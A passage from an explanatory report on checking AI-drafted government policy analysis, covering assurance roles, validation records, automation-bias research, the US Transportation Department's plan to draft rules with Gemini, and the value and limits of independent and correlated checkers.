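A minister cannot hold a language model accountable for a mistake, even if the model does most of the work an analyst used to do. Fourie and colleagues recommend naming a person who is responsible for each decision a model contributes to and who cannot pass that responsibility to the model. In the rent-support example, that person is the official who wrote the prompt, chose the documents and kept one output.

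An official who drafts with AI may feel more like a reviewer than an author, having written little of the draft and read all of it. Under the Government Analysis Function's scheme, this reading counts only as the analyst's own checking, so a draft that nobody else examines has had no assurer. A second language model does not count as an assurer, although the assurer can use one as a tool. That model should preferably come from a different company, because AI judges are biased towards their own work.

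The analyst also has to understand the draft well enough to defend it. An assurer can test this by picking three figures and asking the analyst to explain, without using the AI system, where each came from. Some analysts may struggle to answer. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, which summarises reporting by Politico, describes congressional staff who know less about their own bills because they no longer have to learn the subject to draft them. Fourie and colleagues warn of the same loss of skill in policy offices and advise keeping the ability to work without a model.

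An outside firm can act as analyst, and sometimes as assurer and approver too, but the Government Analysis Function holds the commissioning department accountable for meeting the requirements. The department should therefore ask the firm who filled each role and where it used AI.

### How much checking is enough

The effort spent on checking should be proportionate to the risk, which combines the effect of an error with its likelihood. The Government Analysis Function plots these on a matrix, with likelihood increasing from left to right and effect from bottom to top, so the worst risks are at the top right. Analysts can rarely reduce the effect of an error, because it depends on what the policy does, but more checking makes an error less likely and moves the analysis to the left.

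The risk starts high because an error in the rent reform could take money from thousands of tenants and the method is new to the ministry. The guidance is not to tolerate a high risk, so the team has to add checks. If it can't, the ministry should consider dropping the analysis or transferring the risk. If ministers must go ahead anyway, the commissioner should fully understand the risk. If an outside expert's review lowers the risk to medium, the ministry can proceed with the commissioner's agreement. A suggestion to post a leaflet in May instead of June would be low risk from the start and would only need a colleague to read it.

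The expert's review supplements the tests done by the analyst and the assurer. Analysis should also be checked more if it is complex, is used over a long period, or is relied on heavily for a decision. New methods need more checking too, because confidence in a method grows with repeated testing. If a ministry has used an AI system 20 times without a complaint, however, that is evidence of reliability only if somebody was looking for errors.

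The Government Analysis Function gives extra guidance on black-box models, including most AI models, for each stage of the work.

| Stage | Guidance on black boxes | In the rent-support example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Discuss whether such a model suits the problem, including ethics, data protection and staff skills | Ask whether a spreadsheet could compare the tapers |
| Design | Plan tests against known answers and consider outside review | Have the system cost a past reform first |
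| Analysis | Carry out the planned tests, and test any automatic checks | Give the automatic check a plan that breaks R2 |
| Delivery | The approver confirms that the team has addressed risks and ethics, and may require regular reviews | Ask who will monitor the system if the ministry uses it again |

Much of the design guidance suits a model that a department trains on its own data and runs for years. It covers, for instance, how to divide data into training and test sets and when to retrain. A ministry that asks a commercial chatbot for one recommendation has no training data to divide, so it has to rely more on experts to check the output.

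At the end, an assurance statement briefly describes the checks and the known limits of the analysis. For the rent reform it might read:

> An economist who did not work on the reform checked version 4, with a taper of 0.28. It fails R1, because the 95th percentile of yearly cost is £52.6 million before any allowance for errors in the model. R2.1 passes if the ministry measures income before housing costs. The results for R2.3 and R5 are "cannot tell". The economist compared all 400 factual claims with their sources, and the analyst corrected 21. Lawyers have not yet confirmed R3. This analysis should not be used after 31 March, when award rates change.

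The last sentence sets what the Government Analysis Function calls a sunset date. A statement that the work "has undergone quality assurance" would have been equally true, but the minister would have learned nothing from it. If time ran out before the checks were complete, the statement should also record that.

### What the validation record must hold

The assurance statement is for people who will use the analysis, while the validation record is for anyone who wants to repeat the check, perhaps years later.

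| Item | What to keep | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Exact wording, standing instructions and attached files | Nobody can tell whether the official asked for a cheaper scheme |
| Model version | Full name, date, settings and search tools | A later test uses a different model |
| Outputs | Every run, including rejected drafts | An official can hide five drafts and show the sixth |
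| Sources | A dated copy of each | A web page changes |
| Requirements | The wording in force at the time, with its date | Someone rewords R5 to fit the plan |
| Results | Pass, fail or cannot tell, with the code and the checker's name | "Checked" could mean anything |
| Overrides | Who set a result aside, when and why | A failure disappears |
| Known limits | Whatever nobody checked | Readers assume that someone checked everything |

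Running the prompt again may produce a different recommendation, so the record has to preserve the one that officials checked. A program can also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a character in the file.

The record should keep the original result alongside any override. Suppose the head of policy wants to go ahead although R2.3, the requirement about missed payments, is still marked "cannot tell". R2 came from the minister, so only the minister can accept that risk. The record should then show "cannot tell", followed by the minister's decision and reason.

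Outsiders have begun to ask for much of this information. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher lists eleven questions that his organisation, Governing for Impact, put to the US Office of Personnel Management about a proposed rule. They cover the product, the prompts and outputs, how staff used the outputs, and what validation staff did. They also cover matters missing from the table, such as how the agency bought the product and whether people outside the agency helped use it. Ascher accepts that US law may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI.

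Only the vendor can answer some questions, such as how it trained the model. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes guidance that requires US agencies to obtain information about how the vendors built, trained and modified a language model. The guidance exempts models under free open-source licences. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies.

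### Which changes require a new check

A result applies to one version of the recommendation, one wording of the requirement and one set of data. If any of these changes, the team has to repeat every check that depends on it. New survey figures, for example, would require the team to redo the costing and recheck R5, but would not affect the legal advice. A new prompt, a different model or an extra source document produces a new recommendation, which needs a full check.

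Edits made after approval are easy to overlook. An official might ask a language model to shorten the approved text to two pages, and the short version could change "must" to "should" or drop a sentence protecting current claimants. Ordinary software can highlight every changed word so that the assurer can check each altered passage. If only a spelling has changed, no review is needed beyond this comparison.

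According to Engadget, lawyers in the US House of Representatives have a tool called the Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error if it cannot work out where a change belongs. That error means "cannot tell", which is far more useful to a reviewer than a guess.

### How well people catch AI errors

All these procedures depend on people noticing mistakes. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

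In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw only sound suggestions. The average includes the three cases without errors, so the gap on the other three was probably larger.

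An experiment with management consultants comes closer to policy work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) asked consultants to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. They had chosen a problem on which GPT-4 tended to give a convincing wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70% of those who used GPT-4. A short training session on using the model did not help.

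People may trust advice from other people as much as advice from an algorithm. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This gives some reassurance that people don't defer to algorithms more than to experts, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch errors. Human review also fails when no AI is involved. The Government Analysis Function reports that the UK's Department for Education made an error in its 2024–25 school funding allocations that its own quality assurance did not detect.

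Reviewers may become less likely to spot each error as models improve. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If reviewers of text behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of a more accurate model's errors, though fewer errors will get through overall.

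### Whether human review gives false comfort

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that requiring it therefore makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the human overseer. A minister may read a draft less carefully if a reviewer has signed it, so a weak review could do more harm than no review. Green would require agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

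Review is worth keeping because a reviewer who misses 30% of errors still catches 70%. But a ministry that has never measured the share of errors its reviewers catch doesn't know how much assurance their sign-off provides. It can measure that share and raise it.

Reviewers can form their own view before they see the model's output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs of this kind with 199 people. They reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations alone did, although participants liked the most effective designs least. For a factual claim, the assurer could read the source first, write down what it shows, and then compare this note with the claim. For the costing, the assurer could make a rough estimate by hand before opening the file.

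Active tasks can backfire if finding errors creates more work for the reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably to avoid the extra work. This is another reason to separate the roles, since the assurer only reports errors and the analyst fixes them. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a ministry might also avoid choosing its keenest AI user as assurer.

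Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. Airports use this method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In the ministry, a colleague could add 20 false claims to the 400 real ones without telling the economist which they are. Suppose the economist catches 14 of the 20, or 70%, and also finds 21 real errors. Then

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught = 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30

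The assurance statement should include the estimate that about nine real errors remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which would leave between 3 and 25 errors. It also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the planted errors should resemble mistakes from earlier drafts. The colleague must keep a list of the planted claims, remove them all afterwards, and compare the document with the original file to confirm that none are left.

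The UK's energy department runs training sessions in which staff examine a deliberately sabotaged model, according to the Government Analysis Function.

Reviewers also need enough time. Checking 400 claims at six minutes each takes 40 hours. If a manager allows one working day of seven and a half hours, each claim gets about 68 seconds, which is barely enough to open the source. The ministry could save time by concentrating on the claims that matter most. If the recommendation depends on 40 of the 400, the economist could spend 20 minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the rest, using software to find the relevant passages, for a total of about 25 hours. The commissioner should agree this budget before the draft arrives, and the record should show the hours actually spent.

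### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported that the Transportation Department planned to use a version of Google's Gemini to write federal regulations. The department's rules help prevent plane crashes and gas pipeline explosions. ProPublica based its account on department records and interviews with six employees.

More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the previous month. The presenter asked for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced something resembling a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public document that sets out a planned regulation. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. A quick completeness check would have found this gap. The presenter reportedly told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing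 and that they could deal with any errors.

The officials' main argument is speed. Complex regulations can take months or years, and delaying a safety rule leaves people at risk. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted a draft ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. According to meeting notes, he did not need perfect or even very good rules and said, "We want good enough." The presenter reportedly dismissed most of the explanatory text in the department's notices as "word salad".

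Staff objected that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to putting a high-school intern in charge. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

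Courts use a rule's explanatory text to judge whether the agency had good reasons for the rule. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argues that an agency must independently confirm that this reasoning is complete and reliable, and that proofreading a model's draft may not be enough. He calls the argument reasonable but untested. If he is right, an AI-drafted rule could need about as much human judgement as any other.

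A 40-hour check would fit within the 30-day target, so the target alone does not rule out careful work on a single regulation. Checking many regulations would be harder, because each check takes 120 times as long as the 20-minute draft. Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone". If the department produced 20 such drafts a month, checking their factual claims would take 800 hours and occupy about five people full-time, before anyone examined the rules' likely effects.

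Engadget reports that House lawyers spend longer repairing AI-drafted bills than they would have spent writing them from scratch. The drafts cite statutes incorrectly, for example, or define "state" in a way that leaves out the District of Columbia and tribal nations. These accounts come from Politico's sources rather than a measured comparison, and the drafts came from general chatbots. Rule writers at the Transportation Department might get better results because they know the subject and could catch errors as they write.

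The department has since made some of its formal procedures more demanding. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since 27 May, requires an additional public notice and chance to comment for rules that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year or 75,000 jobs over five years. The department argues that any delay will be minimal and that better rules will outweigh it, a very different position from Zerzan's. The thresholds are based on a rule's economic cost rather than how likely the draft is to contain errors, so a low-cost rule that relaxes a safety inspection might fall below them.

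In July, Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury credited AI with cutting the time to produce software from 18 months to 18 weeks (Washington Technology, *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives*, 2026). Programmers can run software and see it fail within minutes, but a fault in a safety rule may take years to appear, so a claim of similar savings on regulations would need separate evidence. The department also uses AI agents to sort public comments and detect their sentiment, Lee reported in August (*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, 2026). If AI both drafts a rule and sorts the objections to it, officials should read a random sample of the comments themselves.

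### Rules that require internal checks

The U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) now requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate AI results used in a final action document. The published text is headed 26 August 2026, but its effective date is still a placeholder, "JULY XX, 2026". Unlike the UK guidance, the policy does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who ran the AI system. The word "final" may also exclude proposed rules, the stage at which the public can most easily influence a rule.

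The policy's treatment of records could make validation harder. The department deletes prompts and outputs from its generative AI tools after seven days. Staff must first move any official records into an archive, so a careful analyst can preserve everything an assurer needs. But an analyst may not think of five rejected drafts as records. If they aren't archived, they will have been deleted by the time an assurer starts work in the third week of a 30-day schedule.

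Most other requirements apply to the AI system or its use, not to each recommendation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes a committee of experts in safety, security, privacy and civil rights that approves AI uses before staff begin them. Approving the use of Gemini to draft regulations would not involve checking any particular regulation.

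That plan implements a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. For "high-impact" AI, the memorandum requires testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as safety or civil rights. An agency might argue that a draft is no longer a principal basis once an official has revised it, so the amount of revision could affect whether these requirements legally apply.

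Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires peer review for systems above the lowest of its four impact levels, and the review or a summary must be published before launch. The directive covers systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about clients, such as whether to grant someone a benefit. It generally would not cover an AI system that recommended changing the benefit's rules.

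## Independent verification and who checks the checkers

The economist who checks the rent reform did not work on it, but the economist and the analyst both answer to a minister who may want the reform to pass. Someone outside the ministry is freer to report a fault. Government also lacks the warning that businesses get from falling sales. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), the economist Ben Zipperer points out that a company loses sales if it replaces its workers with AI and its product gets worse. A public agency has no profits to lose if its service gets worse.

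### Checks by the producer, the customer and a third party

ISO/IEC classifies checks by the checker's relationship to the work. In a first-party check, an organisation checks its own work. In a second-party check, the checker has a "user interest" in the work, as a buyer or a consumer group does. In a third-party check, the checker is independent of the producer and has no user interest.

All the ministry's internal checks are first-party, including any by a consultant it controls. If a tenants' union hires an economist to examine the reform, the check is second-party, because tenants will live with the result. A foreign university that takes no money from the ministry could do a third-party check. ISO/IEC counts regulators that protect consumers as second parties, since they represent users. Strict third parties are hard to find in public policy, because most people in a country either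 pay for a policy or live under it.

A checker with a stake in the outcome can still be useful. A tenants' union will search hard for households that lose money, and a taxpayers' group for hidden costs, but neither has much reason to look for the problems that concern the other. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) by CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, the choice of checker depends on factors such as the level of risk, the customer's and the regulator's requirements, and how much independence the case needs.

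Accreditation adds another level, in which a further body tests whether a checker is competent, impartial and consistent. In the UK, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this. If a company wants to show that it manages its AI responsibly, a certification body such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) can audit its procedures against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. UKAS assesses BSI against separate standards for certification bodies. Its accreditation is evidence that BSI generally does such audits properly, but UKAS does not repeat the audit of the company, so BSI could still be wrong about it.

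### What exists for AI assurance

More than 524 companies worked in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), but the quality of their services was unclear. No UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates in AI assurance. The roadmap also cites a report by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm.

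The government considered certifying the people who do this work, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the people because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under an established scheme for cybersecurity products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the cost. Experts also still disagree about how to test AI, so certifying one method could wrongly suggest that they agree.

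Progress has been slow. The roadmap promised a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a study of what information checkers need. The consortium started work only in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists founding members including UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research charity. *One year on* (September 2026), from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, described the code and the framework as still under way. A new Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, has opened to help make test results comparable.

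Accreditation for the management standard moved faster. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certification bodies near the end of its pilot and 12 more applying. That November, ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported that BSI had become the first to gain accreditation. The pilot has since ended, and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* invites further applications.

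None of these schemes covers a policy recommendation. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an organisation has sound procedures for managing AI, but a ministry could hold one and still publish a plan that breaks R2. BSI also sells a service that tests algorithms, models and datasets, but not the resulting advice. The roadmap excludes even the certification of AI products.

ISO/IEC's definitions would allow such a scheme, because the thing under assessment can be a claim, a design or a project. Someone would have to write down which recommendations the scheme covers, what they must satisfy and how to test them. Without agreed requirements, an outside expert can offer only an opinion, or as the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A scheme for benefit reforms might require a costing with a stated probability,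 a solver's search for poor households that lose money, and a source for every factual claim.

Outside checkers also need access to information, and the roadmap reports that assurance firms struggle to get it from AI companies, which worry about commercial secrets. This should be less of an obstacle when checking a single recommendation. A checker who has the ministry's validation record, with the prompt, sources and rejected drafts, can test most of the plan without seeing how the model works.

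### Public bodies that test policy analysis

Several public bodies already examine policy analysis, whether a person or a machine drafted it.

| Body | What it examines | After a negative verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), US | Significant draft regulations and their costs and benefits | The agency changes or withdraws the rule, or OIRA returns it |
| Regulatory Policy Committee, UK | Evidence in departments' impact assessments | It publishes a red rating; ministers may proceed |
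| Regulatory Scrutiny Board, EU | The European Commission's impact assessments and some evaluations | Officials revise and resubmit; after a second failure, the Commission's leaders decide |
| Office for Budget Responsibility, UK | Costings of tax and welfare measures | It withholds its certificate or publishes its own estimate |
| Congressional Budget Office, US | Costs of bills | Congress may pass the bill anyway |
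| National Audit Office, UK; Government Accountability Office, US | Spending and results, usually afterwards | It reports to legislators, who can question officials |

OIRA has the most power over a draft, because an agency cannot publish a significant rule until OIRA finishes its review or runs out of time, normally after 90 days. Congress created the office in 1980 to reduce paperwork. President Reagan added the review of regulations a year later, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) notes that this power still comes from executive orders, not a statute. So a president can change it without Congress. In 2025 President Trump extended the review to agencies that had long been exempt, as the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains.

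OIRA may return a rule because the agency's analysis is inadequate or because the rule conflicts with the president's priorities. Yet the yearly counts in Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* add up to about 4,400 reviews from 2017 to January 2026, with no returns. OIRA changes rules instead, as it did with 325 of the 450 it reviewed in 2025. It also reviews some drafts informally before agencies submit them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, so some of its objections don't appear in these counts.

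Agencies withdrew 86 rules from OIRA review in 2025, 71 of them in January, when the presidency changed hands. The same thing happened in 2021, when 67 of the year's 90 withdrawals came in January. Most withdrawals probably reflect a new president's priorities rather than faults that a reviewer found, so the totals are weak evidence of strict checking. The counts also don't distinguish between kinds of change, so they don't show how often OIRA corrected a wrong figure.

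The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews rules through OIRA, may soon produce AI recommendations as well. A bill introduced in January 2026 would have OMB use an AI tool each year to find redundant or outdated regulations, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026). The agency responsible for each regulation would decide what to do. If the agency then proposed a repeal, OMB would review a proposal that its own tool had suggested.

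The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee, a panel of outside experts appointed by ministers, has less power but publishes its verdicts. Under rules from 2023, departments send it their assessments of regulations with large costs for business. It judges only whether the evidence is fit for purpose, not the merits of the policy. In November 2024 it rated the government's assessment of the Employment Rights Bill red, meaning the assessment was not fit for purpose. The rating gave opponents an argument but could not stop the bill, which Parliament passed in December 2025.

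The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board is part of the Commission, whose work it reviews, although half its members apart from the chair come from outside. In ISO/IEC's terms it is close to a first-party checker. It can still send work back, as it did in December 2020 with the assessment behind the EU's AI Act, which passed in March 2021 after officials revised it. But the board can examine only the assessments officials write. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for preparing several urgent proposals without full assessments.

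### Bodies that certify costings and audit results

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) would be the natural outside check on R1 if the rent reform were a real UK measure. Officials estimate what a tax or welfare change will cost, and the OBR questions them and certifies the estimate if it considers it reasonable and central, meaning as likely to be too high as too low. It also rates the uncertainty of costings based on the data, the modelling and how people might respond. Certification would not be enough to validate R1, because the reform's central estimate of £46 million could be reasonable and still leave a 16% chance of exceeding £50 million.

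A fiscal body can change a policy it has no power to block. In March 2025, UK ministers announced cuts to sickness and disability benefits that they expected to save more than £5 billion a year by 2029–30. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimated a smaller saving, and ministers added further cuts a week later, which brought the certified saving to £4.8 billion. The OBR had tested the arithmetic and the assumptions, but by law it may not comment on a policy's merits. Parliament had to decide whether disabled people should bear the loss, and a revolt by the government's own MPs later removed most of the cuts.

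Legislators can also change the baseline against which a bill is measured. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the main US tax and spending act of 2025 would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate leaders preferred a baseline that treated the extension of expiring tax cuts as free, and on that basis the Senate's version appeared to reduce deficits. Each figure could be correct for its baseline. An outside certificate therefore needs to name the baseline, which should be chosen before the results are known. The budget office's December 2024 report on AI covers the technology's effects on the economy and the budget, but does not explain how to check analysis written by an AI system.

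National audit offices usually review spending after it has happened, so they are better placed to compare a forecast with the outcome. They can recommend changes, but the government decides whether to make them. The UK's National Audit Office can examine whether a department used its resources economically, efficiently and effectively, but not whether the policy's objectives were right. It reports to Parliament, where the Public Accounts Committee can call officials to explain themselves. In March 2025 that committee criticised departments for publishing only 33 records of the algorithms they used. In a September 2025 report quoted by FedScoop, the US Government Accountability Office warned that AI agents could misinterpret a user's goal.

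### Court review

Unlike most of these bodies, courts can set a decision aside. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to overturn agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", the standard the court applied in *Hennepin County v. HHS*. The Supreme Court gave its main account of the standard in 1983, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm. The government had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it expected manufacturers to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Court found that officials had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

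Under that ruling, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is wholly implausible. The agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It must also give reasons for repealing a rule, just as it must for adopting one, so an AI-drafted repeal has to meet the same standard as an AI-drafted rule.

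Under this standard, the ministry would have to show that it had considered the households above £1,400 a month that lose up to £88 under the rent reform. A judge would not decide whether protecting poorer households was worth that loss. If the court found the explanation inadequate, the ministry could often adopt the same reform again with better reasons. British judges are similarly reluctant to replace a minister's judgement with their own, and usually ask whether the decision was lawful, rational and fairly made.

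Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions associated with AI, Lee reports. At the panel Government Executive covered, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, said that a model's hidden steps could make it hard for a court to tell whether the agency had reasoned properly. This worry is sound when a figure's only support is that a model produced it. It is weaker when an official can justify each step from the evidence, because judges review the reasons the agency adopts, not how someone first thought of them.

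AI also makes it easy to write reasons for a decision after it has been made. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. Such findings are rare, since judges normally take an agency's stated reasons at face value. Outsiders have another reason to ask for the prompts, because a dated prompt asking for "a justification for closing the scheme" could show that the decision came first.

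Courts can also examine how an agency handled public comments, because US agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule. At the same panel, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could use AI to discard every comment that mentions race or gender. An agency that did so might leave a serious objection unanswered, and a court could overturn the rule for that reason.

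Court review comes late and only if someone sues. A US court generally has to wait for a final decision and a plaintiff harmed by it. In the Learned Societies case, the ruling came 13 months after the grant terminations. A household that loses £8 a month loses £96 a year, far less than a lawyer would charge, so many small losses reach a court only if a charity or union takes up the case. In England and Wales, the claimant must also act promptly, and normally within three months. A policy that nobody challenges may be lawful, or its faults may be too small or too hidden for anyone to sue over.

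### When two checkers make the same mistakes

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. An outside checker can meet that definition and still miss the same faults that the ministry misses. A second check adds less the more the two checkers' errors overlap.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of faults. If their errors are unrelated, they both miss p². If they always miss the same faults, they both miss *p*. The correlation ρ measures where they fall between those extremes, from 0 to 1:

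share both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss 4% of faults (0.2²). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), three times as many.

| Correlation | Faults both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
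| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A weaker second checker whose blind spots differ from the first's can be more useful than a stronger one that shares them. If the first checker misses 20% of faults and the second misses 60%, but their errors are unrelated, the pair misses 12% (0.2 × 0.6). The pair would also miss 12% if the second checker missed only 20% but its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first's.

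Correlated errors also make the results look better than they are. People who count fish in a lake catch some, mark them, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. A ministry could use the same method to estimate its remaining faults from the overlap between two checkers. Suppose a draft has 100 faults, each checker finds 80, and the correlation is 0.5. Together they find 88, and 72 appear on both lists. The formula estimates the total as

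80 × 80 ÷ 72 ≈ 89

The ministry would conclude that about one fault remained, when in fact 12 did. The method works only if the checkers' errors are independent. A large overlap in what they find can mean either that few faults are left or that both checkers look in the same places.

Checkers built on the same language model are likely to have highly correlated errors, because they tend to misread the same phrases. Using models from different suppliers helps, but perhaps less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% is not an estimate of ρ, and most of the questions had little to do with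 policy, but the result is a reason not to assume that ρ is zero.

Checks by different institutions can share errors. A ministry, its regulatory reviewer and the audit office might all buy access to the same model, and a plan would then pass three checks that are legally separate but only partly independent. Each body should disclose which models it used. Human checkers can share errors too, for example if they all work from the ministry's summary and none of them reads the original survey.

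The best way to lower the correlation is to change the method and the material as well as the checker. A logic solver that tests R2.1 will not pass a faulty claim because it is plausibly worded, as a language model might, but a mistake in the translated formula would still make its result unreliable. An outside economist could build a separate costing from the survey data before seeing the ministry's. The ministry can measure the correlation by planting 100 faults and giving the draft to both checkers. If each misses 20 faults and 12 of those are the same, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or 0.5.

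### Who verifies the verifier

If every check needs another check, the work never ends. Accreditation reduces the work because one body can assess many checkers and does so only from time to time. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS rely on peer assessment, in which bodies from different countries examine one another, so no higher body checks them.

That circle can work if its members have reason to be strict, but a more basic weakness of accreditation is that each level may examine the procedures of the level below and never look at the product. In 2010 French regulators discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a respected German certification body, had approved PIP's quality system for years, and PIP had hidden the silicone from TÜV's auditors. A ministry that hires an accredited firm to check an AI-generated recommendation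 should ask whether the firm will read the recommendation or only review the ministry's procedures for using AI.

One way to test a checker is to give it work with a known fault. A ministry could send an outside firm the version of the rent reform with a taper of 0.30, which the ministry knows fails R2.1. If the firm passes that version, the ministry has little reason to trust its opinion of the final one. Auditors test governments in the same way. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office submitted 12 fictitious applications for subsidised health insurance, and 11 succeeded.

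Scoring this test doesn't require another checker, because whoever planted the faults knows the answers. But the score is only rough when there are few planted faults, as with the economist's 20 false claims, and it doesn't measure how well the checker catches kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. A commissioner who writes an unclear requirement will plant faults that reflect the same misunderstanding.

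Publication lets people whom the ministry did not choose repeat the check. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank slightly on average when public debt exceeded 90% of national income, and politicians cited the result in favour of spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student whom no accreditation body would have thought of appointing, could not reproduce it. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and in 2013 he and two colleagues showed that a formula had left out five countries. When they corrected this and some disputed choices of data and weights, average growth at that level of debt was 2.2%.

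Outsiders can check an AI-generated recommendation only if the ministry publishes its validation record and the data behind the costing. Household records are confidential, so outsiders may need to work in a secure room or use artificial data that resemble the real records. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check. A controversial reform will attract economists, but the 300th routine rule of the year may attract no reviewers, and agencies that draft faster with AI will publish more than volunteers can read.

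The chain of checks can also end with elected accountability. A minister who adopts the reform answers to Parliament, and Parliament answers to the voters. Voters and their representatives have the authority, which technical checkers lack, to say which risks are acceptable. But they are no better than the economist or the OBR at finding arithmetic errors. An election also bundles the rent reform with hundreds of other matters, and rural tenants are too few to decide the result. Elected accountability also depends on the other checks, because a legislator can hold a minister to account for a fault only after someone has found it and published it.

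For the rent reform, the ministry could reasonably stop after one outside check. It would plant faults to measure how much that checker misses, publish the results, and leave the remaining risk to the minister. Another checker would be worth paying for only if it was likely to catch faults the first missed.

### Delay and capture

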